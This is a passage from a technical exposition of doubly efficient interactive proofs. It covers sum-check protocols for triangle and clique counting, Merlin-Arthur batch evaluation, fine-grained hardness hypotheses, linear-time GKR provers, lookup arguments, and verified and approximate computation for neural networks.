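The new bounds remove the memory obstacle for some running times. A computation of $n^2$ steps needs only about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ memory, which is nearly linear, so the memory limit is no longer a reason to doubt that it has a doubly efficient proof. The 1975 bound was about $n^2/\log n$. For a computation of $n^3$ steps, however, the new bound is about $n^{1.5}$, which is above the limit for the strict version. With a verifier that runs in time $n^c$, the obstacle disappears for running times up to about $n^{2c}$, but no fixed $c$ covers all of P, because P contains problems with every exponent.

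Reducing the memory to $t^\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$ would remove the obstacle for all of P and imply P ≠ PSPACE. Williams expects it to be difficult to do this by applying the simulation again to each block, because the procedure has to compute a low-degree extension of each block's function, which is harder than running the block.

Using the simulation to reduce a program's memory use and then applying a small-memory protocol does not give a practical prover. Evaluating the extension for one block takes about $2^b$ steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For a program of only a million steps, $b$ is about 4,500, so the honest prover would never finish.

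Asadi and Cleve give a faster tree evaluation procedure that uses slightly more memory, but it does not solve this problem. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the tables that list each node's function, and in the simulation those tables have at least $2^b$ entries.

Evidence also suggests that not all the extensions can be computed much faster. The multilinear extension of a logical formula is zero everywhere exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so evaluating it at a random point over a large field tests whether the formula can be satisfied. Williams points out that a sufficiently fast way to evaluate it would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that testing satisfiability with $n$ variables takes close to $2^n$ steps in the worst case. Extensions of higher degree might still be easier to compute.

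Even an instant simulation would not help with the current small-memory protocols. Their verifier's time grows with roughly the square of the memory, and the square of $\sqrt{t\log t}$ is $t \log t$, which is more than the original running time. **To save the verifier time, this approach would need both a much faster simulation and a verifier whose time depends less steeply on memory.**

### The rate-1 barrier

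For programs that use polynomial memory but run for longer than polynomial time, the obstacle is instead that repeated batching increases the communication. The memory limit does not rule out proofs for these programs, since a polynomial-time verifier implies only that polynomial memory is enough.

As the previous section explained, a protocol that doubles the communication at every level can have only on the order of $\log n$ levels before the communication grows too large. If the prover cuts each run into $n$ pieces, a run of $n^r$ steps takes $r$ levels. If batching multiplies the communication by $g$ at each level, the total increase is a factor of $g^r$. To reach $r = (\log_2 n)^2$, $g$ would have to be about $1 + 1/\log_2 n$. For an input of about a million bits, which would need 400 levels, doubling at each level would multiply the communication by $2^{400}$, while 5% growth would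 multiply it by about 300 million, or roughly $n^{1.4}$.

Chen and colleagues call a batching method "rate-1" if proving $k$ statements takes only $1 + o(1)$ times the communication of proving one, where $o(1)$ shrinks towards zero. Only constructions that use batching as a black box, relying on its guarantees and not on how it works inside, need a rate-1 method to get past $n^{O(\log n)}$.

Existing batching methods are far from rate-1. Their checksums use at least two field elements for every column of the prover's messages, so the checksums alone contain more elements than one complete set of messages. The parties must then also check the remaining claims.

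The direct construction by Chen and colleagues avoids this requirement because the parties execute the protocol for shorter runs openly, so its messages are not wrapped in another layer of checksums at each level. Its overhead comes instead from the number of recursive calls, which currently also limits the running time to $n^{O(\log n)}$. Chen and colleagues have not shown how to reduce the number of calls enough to exceed this limit.

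Breaking this barrier would not by itself settle the question for P, because the verifier's time would still grow with the program's memory, and polynomial-time programs can use memory $n^k$ for any $k$.

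## Checking specific problems faster than solving them

Many individual problems have a structure that gives them a doubly efficient proof, whether or not every problem in P has one. For delegation to be worthwhile, the honest prover's running time should have an exponent close to that of the best known algorithm for the problem, and the verifier's exponent must be smaller.

*Simple Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems for Locally-Characterizable Sets* (Goldreich and Rothblum, 2018) gives proofs for several such problems, built directly from sum-check. The GKR protocol already covers these problems, but the direct proofs are simpler and take on the order of $\log n$ rounds instead of $(\log n)^2$.

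### Counting triangles

A triangle in a graph is a set of three vertices with an edge between every two. To prove how many triangles a graph with $n$ vertices has, label the vertices with strings of $\ell = \log_2 n$ bits, and let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if an edge joins $x$ and $y$ and 0 otherwise. With $\tilde A$ as the multilinear extension of this table, the prover and verifier run sum-check on

$$\sum_{x,y,z \in \{0,1\}^\ell} \tilde A(x,y)\,\tilde A(y,z)\,\tilde A(x,z).$$

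The sum includes each triangle six times, once for each ordering of its vertices. The protocol has one round for each of the $3\ell$ variables. Each variable occurs in two of the three factors, so the prover's polynomials have degree at most 2, and the verifier accepts a false count with probability at most $6\ell/|\mathbb{F}|$. The field needs more than $n^3$ elements so that the total cannot wrap around.

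For example, suppose a graph has four vertices, 00, 01, 10 and 11, with edges joining the first three to one another and one edge from 10 to 11. The graph has one triangle, so the sum is 6. The honest prover's first message is $4 + 2X - 4X^2$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 2, because two of the triangle's vertices have labels that begin with 0 and one has a label that begins with 1.

For a graph with $2^{20}$ vertices, about a million, the protocol takes 60 rounds and the prover sends 180 field elements. With $2^{61}-1$ elements in the field, the error probability is below one in $10^{16}$. At the end, the verifier evaluates $\tilde A$ at three points, which takes about $n^2$ steps from the full table, or about $\log n$ steps per edge from a list of the graph's edges. The prover takes about $n^3$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors.

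A client without a prover could count triangles by squaring the adjacency matrix. Each entry of the square counts the common neighbors of two vertices, and summing these entries over all edges counts every triangle three times. This takes about as long as one matrix multiplication, roughly $n^\omega$ steps, where $\omega$ is the smallest exponent that multiplication algorithms can approach.

The best bound on $\omega$ is now $9/4$. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved this bound in 2026, improving on the previous bound of 2.371177. It also gives an explicit algorithm that uses only integer arithmetic, whereas OpenAI's proof showed only that fast algorithms exist. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) give another proof, which works over every field, in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*.

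The new bound narrows the verifier's advantage. For a million vertices, $n^\omega$ was about 170 times $n^2$ under the earlier bound and is now 32 times. If $\omega$ turned out to be 2, the advantage on dense graphs would disappear, apart from factors smaller than any power of $n$. In practice the comparison is still with the schoolbook method, which takes a million times $n^2$ steps.

The server could instead send the squared matrix and let the client test it with Freivalds' check. This also takes about $n^2$ steps, but the server would have to send $n^2$ numbers, about a trillion for a million vertices, whereas sum-check needs 180.

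### Proving that a graph has no clique of a given size

A clique is a set of vertices with an edge between every two. A server that finds a clique of size $t$ can simply name its members. To prove that there is none, Goldreich and Rothblum multiply one factor for each pair among $t$ vertices:

$$P(z_1,\ldots,z_t) = \prod_{j<k} \tilde A(z_j,z_k).$$

The polynomial $P$ equals 1 if the $t$ vertices form a clique and 0 otherwise, so the graph has no clique of size $t$ exactly when the sum of $P$ over all $n^t$ choices is 0. The parties use a prime field with more than $n^t$ elements and run sum-check for $t \log_2 n$ rounds. The same protocol can verify the number of cliques when it isn't zero.

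Checking the claim that no five people in a network of 1,024 all know one another takes 50 rounds, in which the prover sends 250 field elements. The verifier evaluates $\tilde A$ at ten points, one for each pair among the five people, which takes about ten million steps. The honest prover needs about $10^{15}$ steps.

A naive prover would be much slower because it would go through the whole edge list for each value of $P$. Goldreich and Rothblum avoid most of this work. In round $i$, the prover needs about $n^t/2^i$ values of $P$, and at most $i$ label bits have been replaced by other field elements. The remaining bits rule out most of the entries in the table, so in the early rounds each factor takes only about $2^i$ steps to evaluate. Later rounds need so few values that the prover can go through the whole list for each one and still keep the total time near $n^t$.

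This is still more than solving the problem takes. When $t$ is divisible by 3, an algorithm can build a larger graph whose vertices are the cliques of size $t/3$ and look for triangles in it. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) gives its running time as $n^{\omega t/3}$, which is $n^{4.5}$ for cliques of size 6. The sum-check prover takes about $n^6$, or 33,000 times as long on a graph with 1,024 vertices. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) mentions a faster clique algorithm from 2026, which would widen the gap.

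### One round for each vertex of the clique

Goldreich presents another proof by the same two authors that reduces both the prover's work and the number of rounds, and does not use sum-check. It starts from the fact that every clique of size $t$ has $t$ members, so $t$ times the number of such cliques equals the sum, over all vertices, of the number of cliques of size $t-1$ among that vertex's neighbors. In the four-vertex example, the vertices have 1, 1, 1 and 0 edges among their neighbors, and the total is 3 because the graph has one triangle, which is counted once for each of its three vertices.

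This turns one claim into $n$ claims about smaller cliques, which the parties merge as follows:

1. They describe each neighborhood by weights, with 1 for a neighbor and 0 for any other vertex. A clique counts as the product of its members' weights, so cliques outside the neighborhood count as 0.
2. Each vertex has one weight in each of the $n$ neighborhoods. A polynomial of degree at most $n-1$ passes through these $n$ weights. Using the polynomials as weights gives a single polynomial $Q$, of degree at most $(t-1)(n-1)$, whose values at $1,\ldots,n$ are the $n$ counts.
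3. The prover sends $Q$. The verifier checks that the $n$ counts add up to $t$ times the claimed number, draws a random field element $r$, and computes every vertex's new weight at $r$.
4. The new claim is that $Q(r)$ is the weighted number of cliques of size $t-1$.

In later rounds, the verifier multiplies each count by that vertex's current weight before adding them up. After $t-2$ rounds, the claim is about weighted edges, which the verifier adds up itself. The verifier's total time is about $t^2n^2$.

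The prover can find $Q$ from fewer than $tn$ of its values, computing each one as a weighted clique count with fast matrix multiplication. This takes time about $n^{1+\omega\lceil (t-1)/3\rceil}$ for fixed $t$. With $\omega = 9/4$, the exponent falls from 4 to 3.25 for cliques of size 4, and from 10 to 7.75 for size 10. For size 5, the exponent is 5.5 because the formula rounds up, so the sum-check prover has the better bound. The messages are also longer, with about $tn$ field elements in each round instead of $t$.

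### Locally characterizable sets

The sum-check proof for cliques works because many small conditions, each easy to test, decide the answer. Goldreich and Rothblum define a class of problems with this property, called locally characterizable sets. For some constant $c$, an input of length $n$ belongs to such a set exactly when it satisfies all of $n^c$ local conditions. Each condition depends on at most a power of $\log n$ input positions. Formulas whose size is also a power of $\log n$ compute which positions a condition reads and whether their values violate it.

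Graphs with no clique of size $t$ form such a set, with one condition for each choice of $t$ vertices. Lists of numbers in which no $t$ entries add up to zero also form such a set.

Arithmetization turns the formulas into polynomials, and the parties run sum-check on the number of violated conditions, which should be zero. In its last step, the verifier evaluates the input's low-degree extension at one point for each input position that a condition reads, which takes about $n$ steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, the costs are:

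| | Basic version | With parameter $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's time | $n$ | $hn$ |
| Honest prover's time | $n^{c+1}$ | $hn^{c+1}$ |
| Rounds | $c\log_2 n$ | $c\log_2 n/\log_2 h$ |

The parameter $h$ is the number of values each sum-check variable runs over, so a larger $h$ means fewer variables. With $h = n^{0.1}$ and $c = 3$, the protocol takes 30 rounds for every input length. The general small-memory protocol also takes a constant number of rounds, but that number grows exponentially with the exponent of the running time, while in this protocol it grows linearly.

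The exponent in the prover's running time can be a serious drawback. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three of $n$ numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes $n^2$ steps, but the honest prover takes about $n^4$ to show that no such three exist.

The method extends to conditions of the form "for every choice there exists another choice". A dominating set is a set of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbor in it. A graph has no dominating set of size $t$ if, for every $t$ vertices, some further vertex is adjacent to none of them. Sum-check cannot handle "there exists" directly here, because the number of suitable further vertices varies with the choice of $t$ vertices. Goldreich and Rothblum instead have the verifier test whether a random subset contains an odd number of suitable vertices. This happens about half the time if a suitable vertex exists, and never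 if none does. Repeating the test on the order of $\log n$ times makes errors rare over all choices. The verifier sends a short random seed that generates the subsets, since sending them in full would take too long.

### Proofs in a single message

In a Merlin-Arthur proof, the prover sends one message, and the verifier then tosses coins and decides whether to accept. A client can therefore store the server's message and check it later without contacting the server again. *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) gives such proofs for batch evaluation, which means evaluating a circuit on many inputs at once.

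Suppose the circuit computes a polynomial $C$ of degree $d$, and the verifier wants its values at the points $a_1,\ldots,a_k$. Both parties construct a curve $g$ with $g(i) = a_i$ whose coordinates are polynomials of degree at most $k-1$. The prover sends the one-variable polynomial $R(z) = C(g(z))$, which has degree at most $d(k-1)$. The verifier draws a random $r$, evaluates the circuit once at $g(r)$, and compares the result with $R(r)$. If they match, the verifier takes $R(1),\ldots,R(k)$ as the answers.

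For example, let $C(x,y) = xy$, with the points $(1,4)$, $(2,6)$ and $(3,8)$, over the field with 1,009 elements. The curve through these points is $g(z) = (z,\,2z+2)$, so the prover sends $R(z) = 2z^2+2z$. If the verifier draws 10, it computes $R(10) = 220$ and $C(g(10)) = 10 \times 22 = 220$. These match, so it accepts $R(1) = 4$, $R(2) = 12$ and $R(3) = 24$ as the values of $C$ at the three points. A wrong polynomial of degree 2 would pass for at most 2 of the 1,009 possible draws.

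Evaluating a circuit with $s$ gates separately at $k$ points takes about $ks$ steps. The verifier takes about $k+s$ steps, times factors for the degree and the number of variables. The saving is largest when the problem is split so that $k$ and $s$ are about equal.

A prover can help a verifier count the satisfying assignments of a formula with $n$ variables. They use a circuit that takes a setting of the first half of the variables and adds up the formula's values over all $2^{n/2}$ settings of the second half. The prover gives the circuit's value for each of the $2^{n/2}$ settings of the first half, and the verifier adds these values up. Checking takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, apart from polynomial factors, instead of $2^n$. For 60 variables, that is about a billion steps instead of a billion billion.

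Counting orthogonal vectors works in a similar way. Two vectors of zeros and ones are orthogonal if no coordinate is 1 in both. Given vectors $v_1,\ldots,v_n$ with $d$ coordinates, the polynomial

$$C(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{j=1}^{d} (1 - y_j v_{ij})$$

counts the vectors orthogonal to $y$. Its circuit has about $nd$ gates, and the prover gives its values at all $n$ vectors. The verifier's time is about $nd$, so the exponent of $n$ is 1. Comparing all pairs takes $n^2d$ steps, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, report only improvements smaller than any power of $n$.

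### Preparing a proof at the cost of solving

Björklund and Kaski (2016), in *How Proofs are Prepared at Camelot*, adapted batch evaluation to prepare single-message proofs. For several problems, preparing the proof takes essentially the same total work as running the best sequential algorithm known at the time.

Their method also divides the work among many machines. Each machine computes the proof polynomial's values at a few points, and together they compute more values than are needed to determine the polynomial. Error correction then recovers the correct polynomial even if a limited number of machines fail or return wrong values. Anyone can check the finished proof at a random point.

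For cliques of size $t$, preparation takes about $n^{\omega t/3}$ steps and checking takes about $n^{\omega t/6}$, the square root of the preparation time. Here $\omega$ refers to matrix multiplication over the integers, and *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) outlines how the bound of $9/4$ extends to that case. For cliques of size 6, this gives:

| Proof | Prover's time | Verifier's time | Rounds |
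|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-check | $n^6$ | $n^2$ | $6\log_2 n$ |
| Merging neighborhoods | $n^{5.5}$ | $n^2$ | 4 |
| Williams | polynomial | $n^5$ | one message |
| Björklund and Kaski | $n^{4.5}$ | $n^{2.25}$ | one message |

Solving the problem through matrix multiplication also takes $n^{4.5}$ steps, so a server that uses Björklund and Kaski's method does almost no extra work to produce the proof. The client's time exceeds the interactive verifier's by a factor of only $n^{0.25}$, which is less than 6 for 1,024 vertices. However, the server's message is much longer than the sum-check prover's messages, which total only a few hundred field elements.

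### Fast proofs and hardness hypotheses

Theorists often argue that a problem is hard by showing that a fast algorithm for it would contradict a hypothesis about satisfiability. A $k$-CNF formula is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of at most $k$ variables or negated variables. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which testing whether a $k$-CNF formula on $n$ variables is satisfiable takes at least about $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps.

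The Merlin-Arthur form of SETH is the stronger claim that even checking a one-message proof of unsatisfiability takes close to $2^n$ steps. Williams refuted it in 2016 with a proof that takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps to check. This did not refute SETH, because it gives no fast way to find the proof.

His proof also left open the nondeterministic form, NSETH, in which the verifier tosses no coins. Without a random point, the verifier cannot compare the two polynomials as quickly. In 2016, Marco Carmosino and five co-authors used NSETH to show that certain hardness arguments cannot work. In 3SUM, for example, three numbers that add up to zero prove that a solution exists. The same paper shows how to prove that no solution exists, with a proof that a verifier can check in about $n^{1.5}$ steps without coins. Suppose a deterministic reduction from satisfiability showed that 3SUM needs about $n^2$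 steps. A prover could then run the reduction on an unsatisfiable formula and attach a proof for each 3SUM question that came up. The verifier could check everything in much less than $2^n$ steps, which contradicts NSETH, so no such reduction exists if NSETH holds.

*Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026) sets out the limits of this theorem. The theorem covers deterministic reductions and randomized ones that never err, but extending it to reductions that can err requires assuming a stronger version of NSETH. It doesn't cover reductions from other hypotheses, such as those about cliques.

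In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced algorithms that refute SETH. As Brunner and colleagues report, for every fixed $k$ the algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a $k$-CNF formula in time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

NSETH also fails, since a verifier can run such an algorithm without any proof. The theorem of Carmosino and his co-authors is still valid, but its premise is false, so it no longer rules anything out. Goldreich and Rothblum had also cited the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis as a reason to think the exponent for finding cliques must grow in proportion to $t$. The new algorithms refute that hypothesis too.

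With base-2 logarithms and no hidden constant, the new bound falls below $2^{n/2}$ only for formulas with more than $2^{256}$ variables, so Williams's proof has the better bound at any realistic size. Brunner and colleagues note that the corresponding hypothesis for formulas with clauses of unlimited length is still open. Williams's argument that some low-degree extensions are slow to compute can use that hypothesis instead.

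The 3SUM hypothesis, that the problem takes close to $n^2$ steps, was also refuted in October 2026, when Alman and Vassilevska Williams published an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's Claude that takes $n^{1.9992}$ steps. They also reduced the time for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of $n$ points from about $n^3$ to $n^{2.9995}$. They give Merlin-Arthur checking times of about $n$ for 3SUM and $n^2$ for shortest paths, so checking is still faster than solving by a factor of almost $n$ for both problems.

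## Lowering the prover's cost in practice

The proofs in the previous section take little computation to produce because each one uses the structure of a single problem. For general circuits, a direct implementation of the GKR prover takes about $S^3$ steps for $S$ gates. For a layer of $2^{20}$ gates, that is about $10^{18}$ steps, or 36 years at a billion steps per second. Evaluating the layer takes about a millisecond. Between 2011 and 2019, researchers reduced the prover's work to a constant number of steps per gate.

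### One pass over the gates in each round

The cube comes from the original protocol summing over three labels, one for a gate and one for each of its two inputs. With 20-bit labels, the sum has $2^{60}$ terms. The shorter formula leaves out the gate's own label but still has $2^{40}$ terms.

Almost all of these terms are zero, because each gate takes its values from only one pair of gates. *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler, 2011) used this to reduce the prover's time to the order of $S \log S$. In any round, each gate contributes to only one term of the sum, so the prover can go through the list of gates once per round, adding each gate's contribution to the right total. It stores a weight for each gate and updates it after every challenge. For the layer of $2^{20}$ gates, sixty rounds take about 63 million of these steps.

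Cormode and colleagues also implemented the protocol and judged the result not yet practical for everyday use. Their verifier does not have to store its input. It chooses all its random values in advance, so it already knows the point at which it will need to evaluate the input's extension, and it keeps a running total for that point as it uploads the data. A retailer, for example, could forward each sale to a server as it happens and keep only a few numbers.

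Other teams built on this implementation. Thaler reports that one parallel version made the prover 40 to 100 times faster. Vu, Setty, Blumberg and Walfish added a compiler that let programmers write ordinary code instead of designing circuits. The compiled circuits had irregular wiring, so the verifier had to spread its preprocessing over a batch of inputs.

### A table that halves in every round

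A prover that goes through every gate in every round repeats a lot of work. It can avoid this by storing a table of values and shrinking the table after each challenge. If $T$ is the current table and $r$ is the challenge for the first remaining variable, the new table is

$$T'[p] = T[0p] + r\,\bigl(T[1p] - T[0p]\bigr),$$

where $0p$ and $1p$ are the label $p$ with a 0 or a 1 in front. Each new entry takes one multiplication and replaces two old ones.

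For example, take a table with the eight entries 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 over the field with 97 elements. The prover claims that they add up to 31, and the challenges are 5, 3 and 10.

| Stage | Table | Prover's polynomial at 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 | 9 and 22 |
| After challenge 5 | 13, 41, 91, 26 | 54 and 20 |
| After challenge 3 | 53, 93 | 53 and 93 |
| After challenge 10 | 65 | |

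The prover computes each message by summing the first and second halves of the table separately. The last entry, 65, is the value of the table's extension at (5, 3, 10). The three updates take $4+2+1=7$ multiplications. For a table of $2^{20}$ entries, all twenty updates take about a million multiplications, while going through the full table in every round would take about 21 million steps.

When the prover sums a product of several extensions, it keeps one table for each factor. It also needs the factors' values at other points, such as $X=2$, and gets them by extending the line through each pair of entries. The first pair in the example is 3 and 5, so the value at 2 is 7.

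The tables did not help with the sum that Cormode and colleagues used, which runs over three labels. With 20-bit labels, this sum has more terms than the layer has gates until 40 of the 60 rounds are over. Until then, grouping the gates by term saves nothing, because each gate may be alone in its group.

Thaler therefore replaced the sum with a smaller one for circuits with regular wiring. Suppose every gate $p$ multiplies the two gates below it labeled $p0$ and $p1$. Then

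$$V_{i-1}(z) = \sum_{p} \beta(z,p)\,V_i(p,0)\,V_i(p,1),$$

where $\beta(z,p)$ is the multilinear polynomial that equals 1 when two labels are the same and 0 when they differ. This sum runs over one label instead of three, so the halving tables work from the first round and the prover's total time is proportional to $S$. The polynomials have degree 3 instead of 2, but there are fewer of them. A layer of a million gates takes about 80 field elements of communication, compared with 141 for the version described earlier. The same method works whenever each bit of an input's label depends on at most one bit of the gate's label, with some further conditions.

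In Thaler's experiments, this prover was 200 to 250 times faster than the implementation by Cormode and colleagues. It took less than ten times as long as a C++ program that simply evaluated the circuit. Running the prover on a graphics processor made it about 30 times faster again.

These measurements date from 2013 and compare the prover with circuit evaluation, which can be much slower than an ordinary program for the same task. One of the two test problems was to count the nonzero entries in a list. The circuit does this by raising each entry to the power $q-1$, where $q$ is the size of the field, because the result is 1 for every nonzero entry and 0 for zero. With $q = 2^{61}-1$, that takes about 120 multiplications per entry, while an ordinary program makes one comparison.

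### Matrix products at almost no extra cost

Thaler gave a separate protocol for matrix multiplication, in which the prover can use any algorithm to find the product. If that algorithm takes $T(n)$ steps for $n \times n$ matrices, the prover takes $T(n) + O(n^2)$ steps.

Write $\tilde A$, $\tilde B$ and $\tilde C$ for the multilinear extensions of the two matrices and their product, with row and column labels as variables. Then

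$$\tilde C(x,y) = \sum_{z} \tilde A(x,z)\,\tilde B(z,y).$$

The verifier evaluates $\tilde C$ at a random point using the matrix it received, and the parties run sum-check over $z$. With the $2 \times 2$ matrices from the introduction, the extensions are $\tilde A(x,z) = 1+2x+z$ and $\tilde B(z,y) = 5+2z+y$. If the verifier draws $x=2$ and $y=3$, the correct product gives $\tilde C(2,3)=100$, which is 3 in the field with 97 elements. The honest prover sends $(5+X)(8+2X)$, whose values at 0 and 1, 40 and 60, sum to 100. If the prover had returned 51 instead of 50 in the product matrix, the verifier would have computed 106, which is 9 in the field, and the prover would have had to prove a false claim about the sum.

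For $n=1024$, sum-check takes 10 rounds, and the prover sends 30 field elements. The prover does about two million multiplications to reduce the matrices to two vectors, or 0.2% of the billion in the schoolbook product.

Freivalds' check requires even less work from the prover, but the client needs to see the product. Sum-check turns a claim about a product into claims about one value of each factor. If a factor is itself the product of two other matrices, the parties can apply sum-check again, so the prover never has to send the intermediate matrix. Thaler used this to verify the diameter of a directed graph, the greatest distance between any two vertices, with communication that grows only as a power of $\log n$.

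### A linear prover for any layered circuit

Thaler's linear-time prover needs regular wiring. In 2019, Tiancheng Xie and four co-authors removed this restriction with a proof system called Libra. They split the sum-check for each layer into two phases, one for each input label. For multiplication gates, the sum can be written as

$$\sum_b V_i(b)\,h(b), \qquad h(b) = \sum_c \mathrm{mult}_i(z,b,c)\,V_i(c).$$

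The prover fills in the table for $h$ in one pass over the gates. For each multiplication gate with inputs $b$ and $c$, it multiplies the gate's weight at $z$ by the value of $c$ and adds the result to entry $b$. It then has two tables of ordinary size, which it halves in every round. Once the challenges have fixed $b$, it makes a second pass over the gates to build a table for $c$. Addition gates need similar tables.

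In the example circuit from the GKR section, the inputs are 3, 2, 5 and 4, and the true value of $V_1(23)$ is 37. At $z=23$ the two multiplication gates have weights $-22$ and 23, so the table for $h$ is $-44$, 0, 92 and 0. Multiplying each entry by the corresponding input and adding the products gives $-132+460=328$, which is 37 in the field with 97 elements.

The following counts leave out constant factors, except that the second row includes the number of rounds:

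| Prover | Steps for $S$ gates | One layer of $2^{20}$ gates | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct implementation | $S^3$ | $10^{18}$ | any |
| Cormode and colleagues | $S\log S$ | $6 \times 10^7$ | any |
| Thaler | $S$ | $10^6$ | regular |
| Libra | $S$ | $10^6$ | any |

### Smaller numbers, lookups and fewer commitments

The number of steps is already linear, so designers of current systems concentrate on making each step faster. One way is to use a smaller field. Multiplying two 256-bit numbers, each stored in four 64-bit words, takes 16 word multiplications by the schoolbook method, before reducing the result. Multiplying two elements of a field with about $2^{31}$ elements takes only one word multiplication before reduction.

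The verifier draws its challenges from a larger field, often with about $2^{124}$ elements, that contains the small one, because drawing them from the small field would make the soundness error too large. All the prover's table entries are still in the small field during the first round, which accounts for about half of the prover's total work.

Provers can keep the numbers small for a few more rounds by postponing the multiplication by challenges. Suppose the sum is over products of two tables. After the first challenge $r$, each term has the form

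$$\bigl(f_0 + r(f_1-f_0)\bigr)\bigl(g_0 + r(g_1-g_0)\bigr).$$

The prover can multiply this out and add up the coefficients of 1, $r$ and $r^2$ separately over the whole table. If the original entries are small integers, the prover can compute these totals using only fast arithmetic, then multiply by $r$ and $r^2$ once at the end. This requires more multiplications, so it saves time only in the first few rounds.

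Lookup arguments help with operations that are awkward to write as polynomials, such as comparing two numbers. A circuit would have to split the numbers into bits and check each bit. Instead, the parties can agree on a table of all valid inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every result it used appears there. In one common method, the prover states how often it used each table entry $t$, as a number $m_t$, and the verifier tests the identity

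$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\gamma - v_i} = \sum_t \frac{m_t}{\gamma - t}$$

at a random $\gamma$. If the prover used the values 2, 2 and 3, both sides equal $2/(\gamma-2)+1/(\gamma-3)$. A value of 5 that is not in the table would add $1/(\gamma-5)$ to the left side, and nothing on the right could match it. The prover has to fix all the $v_i$ and $m_t$ before it learns $\gamma$, which usually requires a cryptographic commitment.

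Committing to a value typically takes the prover much more work than handling it in sum-check, so designers also try to minimize the number of committed values. Some proof systems commit to every intermediate value of a computation. With GKR, the prover needs to commit only to inputs that the verifier does not have, because the protocol ties the values in every other layer to the input. For the earlier circuit of 100 layers with $2^{20}$ gates each, the prover commits to about one million values instead of 105 million.

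### Proofs for neural networks

Neural networks suit these methods fairly well because matrix products make up most of their arithmetic. A layer that multiplies a $4096 \times 4096$ matrix of weights by the data for 512 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, performs about 8.6 billion multiplications. Thaler's protocol adds about 19 million, or 0.2%, to reduce the two matrices to vectors. If the weights and data are integers small enough not to wrap around in the field, the server can still compute the product with its usual fast arithmetic.

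The saving depends on having many tokens. For one token, the product takes 17 million multiplications, and reducing the weight matrix to a vector takes another 17 million. A verifier that holds the weights also needs about 17 million steps to evaluate their extension at the final point, so it could compute the product itself with about the same work. A model generates its answer one token at a time, but the server can wait until the answer is complete and prove the products for all the tokens together.

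A network also applies functions that are not polynomials between the matrix products, commonly one that replaces every negative number with zero. Lookup arguments can handle these functions, but they add work that depends on the number of values and the size of the tables. The overhead of a complete proof is therefore higher than the figure for matrix products alone.

### Rounding in a finite field

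Neural networks and scientific programs usually use floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of digits and round after every operation. Finite-field arithmetic has no rounding. The usual solution is quantization, in which the server replaces each real number with a scaled integer. In an example from *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation*, earlier protocols can verify that $1.11 \times 2.22 = 2.4642$, but not that the result rounds to 2.46, so every multiplication adds digits.

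Without rounding, the numbers in a neural network soon become too large for the field. With 8-bit weights and data, a sum of 4,096 products needs about 28 bits. The next layer needs 48 bits and the one after that 68, which is too many for a field with $2^{61}$ elements.

The server can prove a rounding step by supplying a quotient and a remainder. For example, $111 \times 222 = 24{,}642 = 100 \times 246 + 42$, so the rounded result is 246, which stands for 2.46. The verifier must check that the remainder is between 0 and 99 and that the quotient is small. Otherwise the server could choose any remainder, because division by 100 always has an exact answer in a finite field of suitable size. These range checks add work after every layer.

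The proof then shows that the server carried out the quantized computation exactly, but the client may care about the original program instead. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues point out in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (2026) that the original program may not have a single exact result. Floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, and programmers usually can't control that order on a graphics processor, so running the same program twice can give slightly different results.

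### Sum-check with a tolerance

Bitan and colleagues instead let both parties compute approximately. Their protocol works directly with real or complex numbers, and the verifier accepts each equation if the two sides differ by at most a small tolerance. The tolerance starts at $\delta$ and halves each round, as does the number of terms in the sum. The verifier should reject if the error in the claimed sum is greater than a larger bound $\Delta$.

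The tolerance lets a cheating prover shrink the error a little in every round, whereas in exact sum-check a false claim stays false until a lucky challenge makes it true. Suppose the challenges are random real numbers between 0 and 1, and the current claim is wrong by $e$. The prover can add $e(1-X)$ to the correct polynomial. The added term equals $e$ at 0 and 0 at 1, so the polynomial passes the sum test, and a challenge $r$ leaves an error of only $e(1-r)$. After 30 rounds, the error has typically shrunk by a factor of several trillion, while the tolerance has shrunk by a factor of about a billion. About half the time, this simple strategy succeeds with an initial error 7,000 times larger than $\delta$.

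The soundness analysis therefore has to follow the error through all the rounds. With $v$ variables, degree $d$ and $N$ possible challenges, the verifier accepts a claim whose error exceeds $\Delta$ with probability at most

$$\frac{vd}{N} + 2^v\left(\frac{v\delta}{\Delta}\right)^{1/c_d}.$$

The constant $c_d$ is about $3d$ for real numbers and about $2d$ for complex numbers. The first term is the same as in exact sum-check. The second term is small only if $\delta$ is far smaller than $\Delta$, so both parties have to compute to a much higher precision than the accuracy they want to prove.

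When the verifier checks a sum of $2^{30}$ products of two numbers using complex-valued challenges, it needs 111 extra bits of precision to catch a false claim half the time. With 227 extra bits, it accepts a false claim with probability below $2^{-30}$. A double-precision number has only 53 bits of precision, so the parties would need several machine words for each number.

The original sum-check needs even more bits when run with exact real or complex arithmetic. Ignoring constant factors, 30 variables of degree 2 and an error of $2^{-40}$ require about 2,400 bits with exact arithmetic and 170 with the approximate protocol. Mapping exact fractions into a large random finite field can need fewer bits than either. Bitan and colleagues argue that their prover would still do less work overall, because it performs far fewer operations at high precision.

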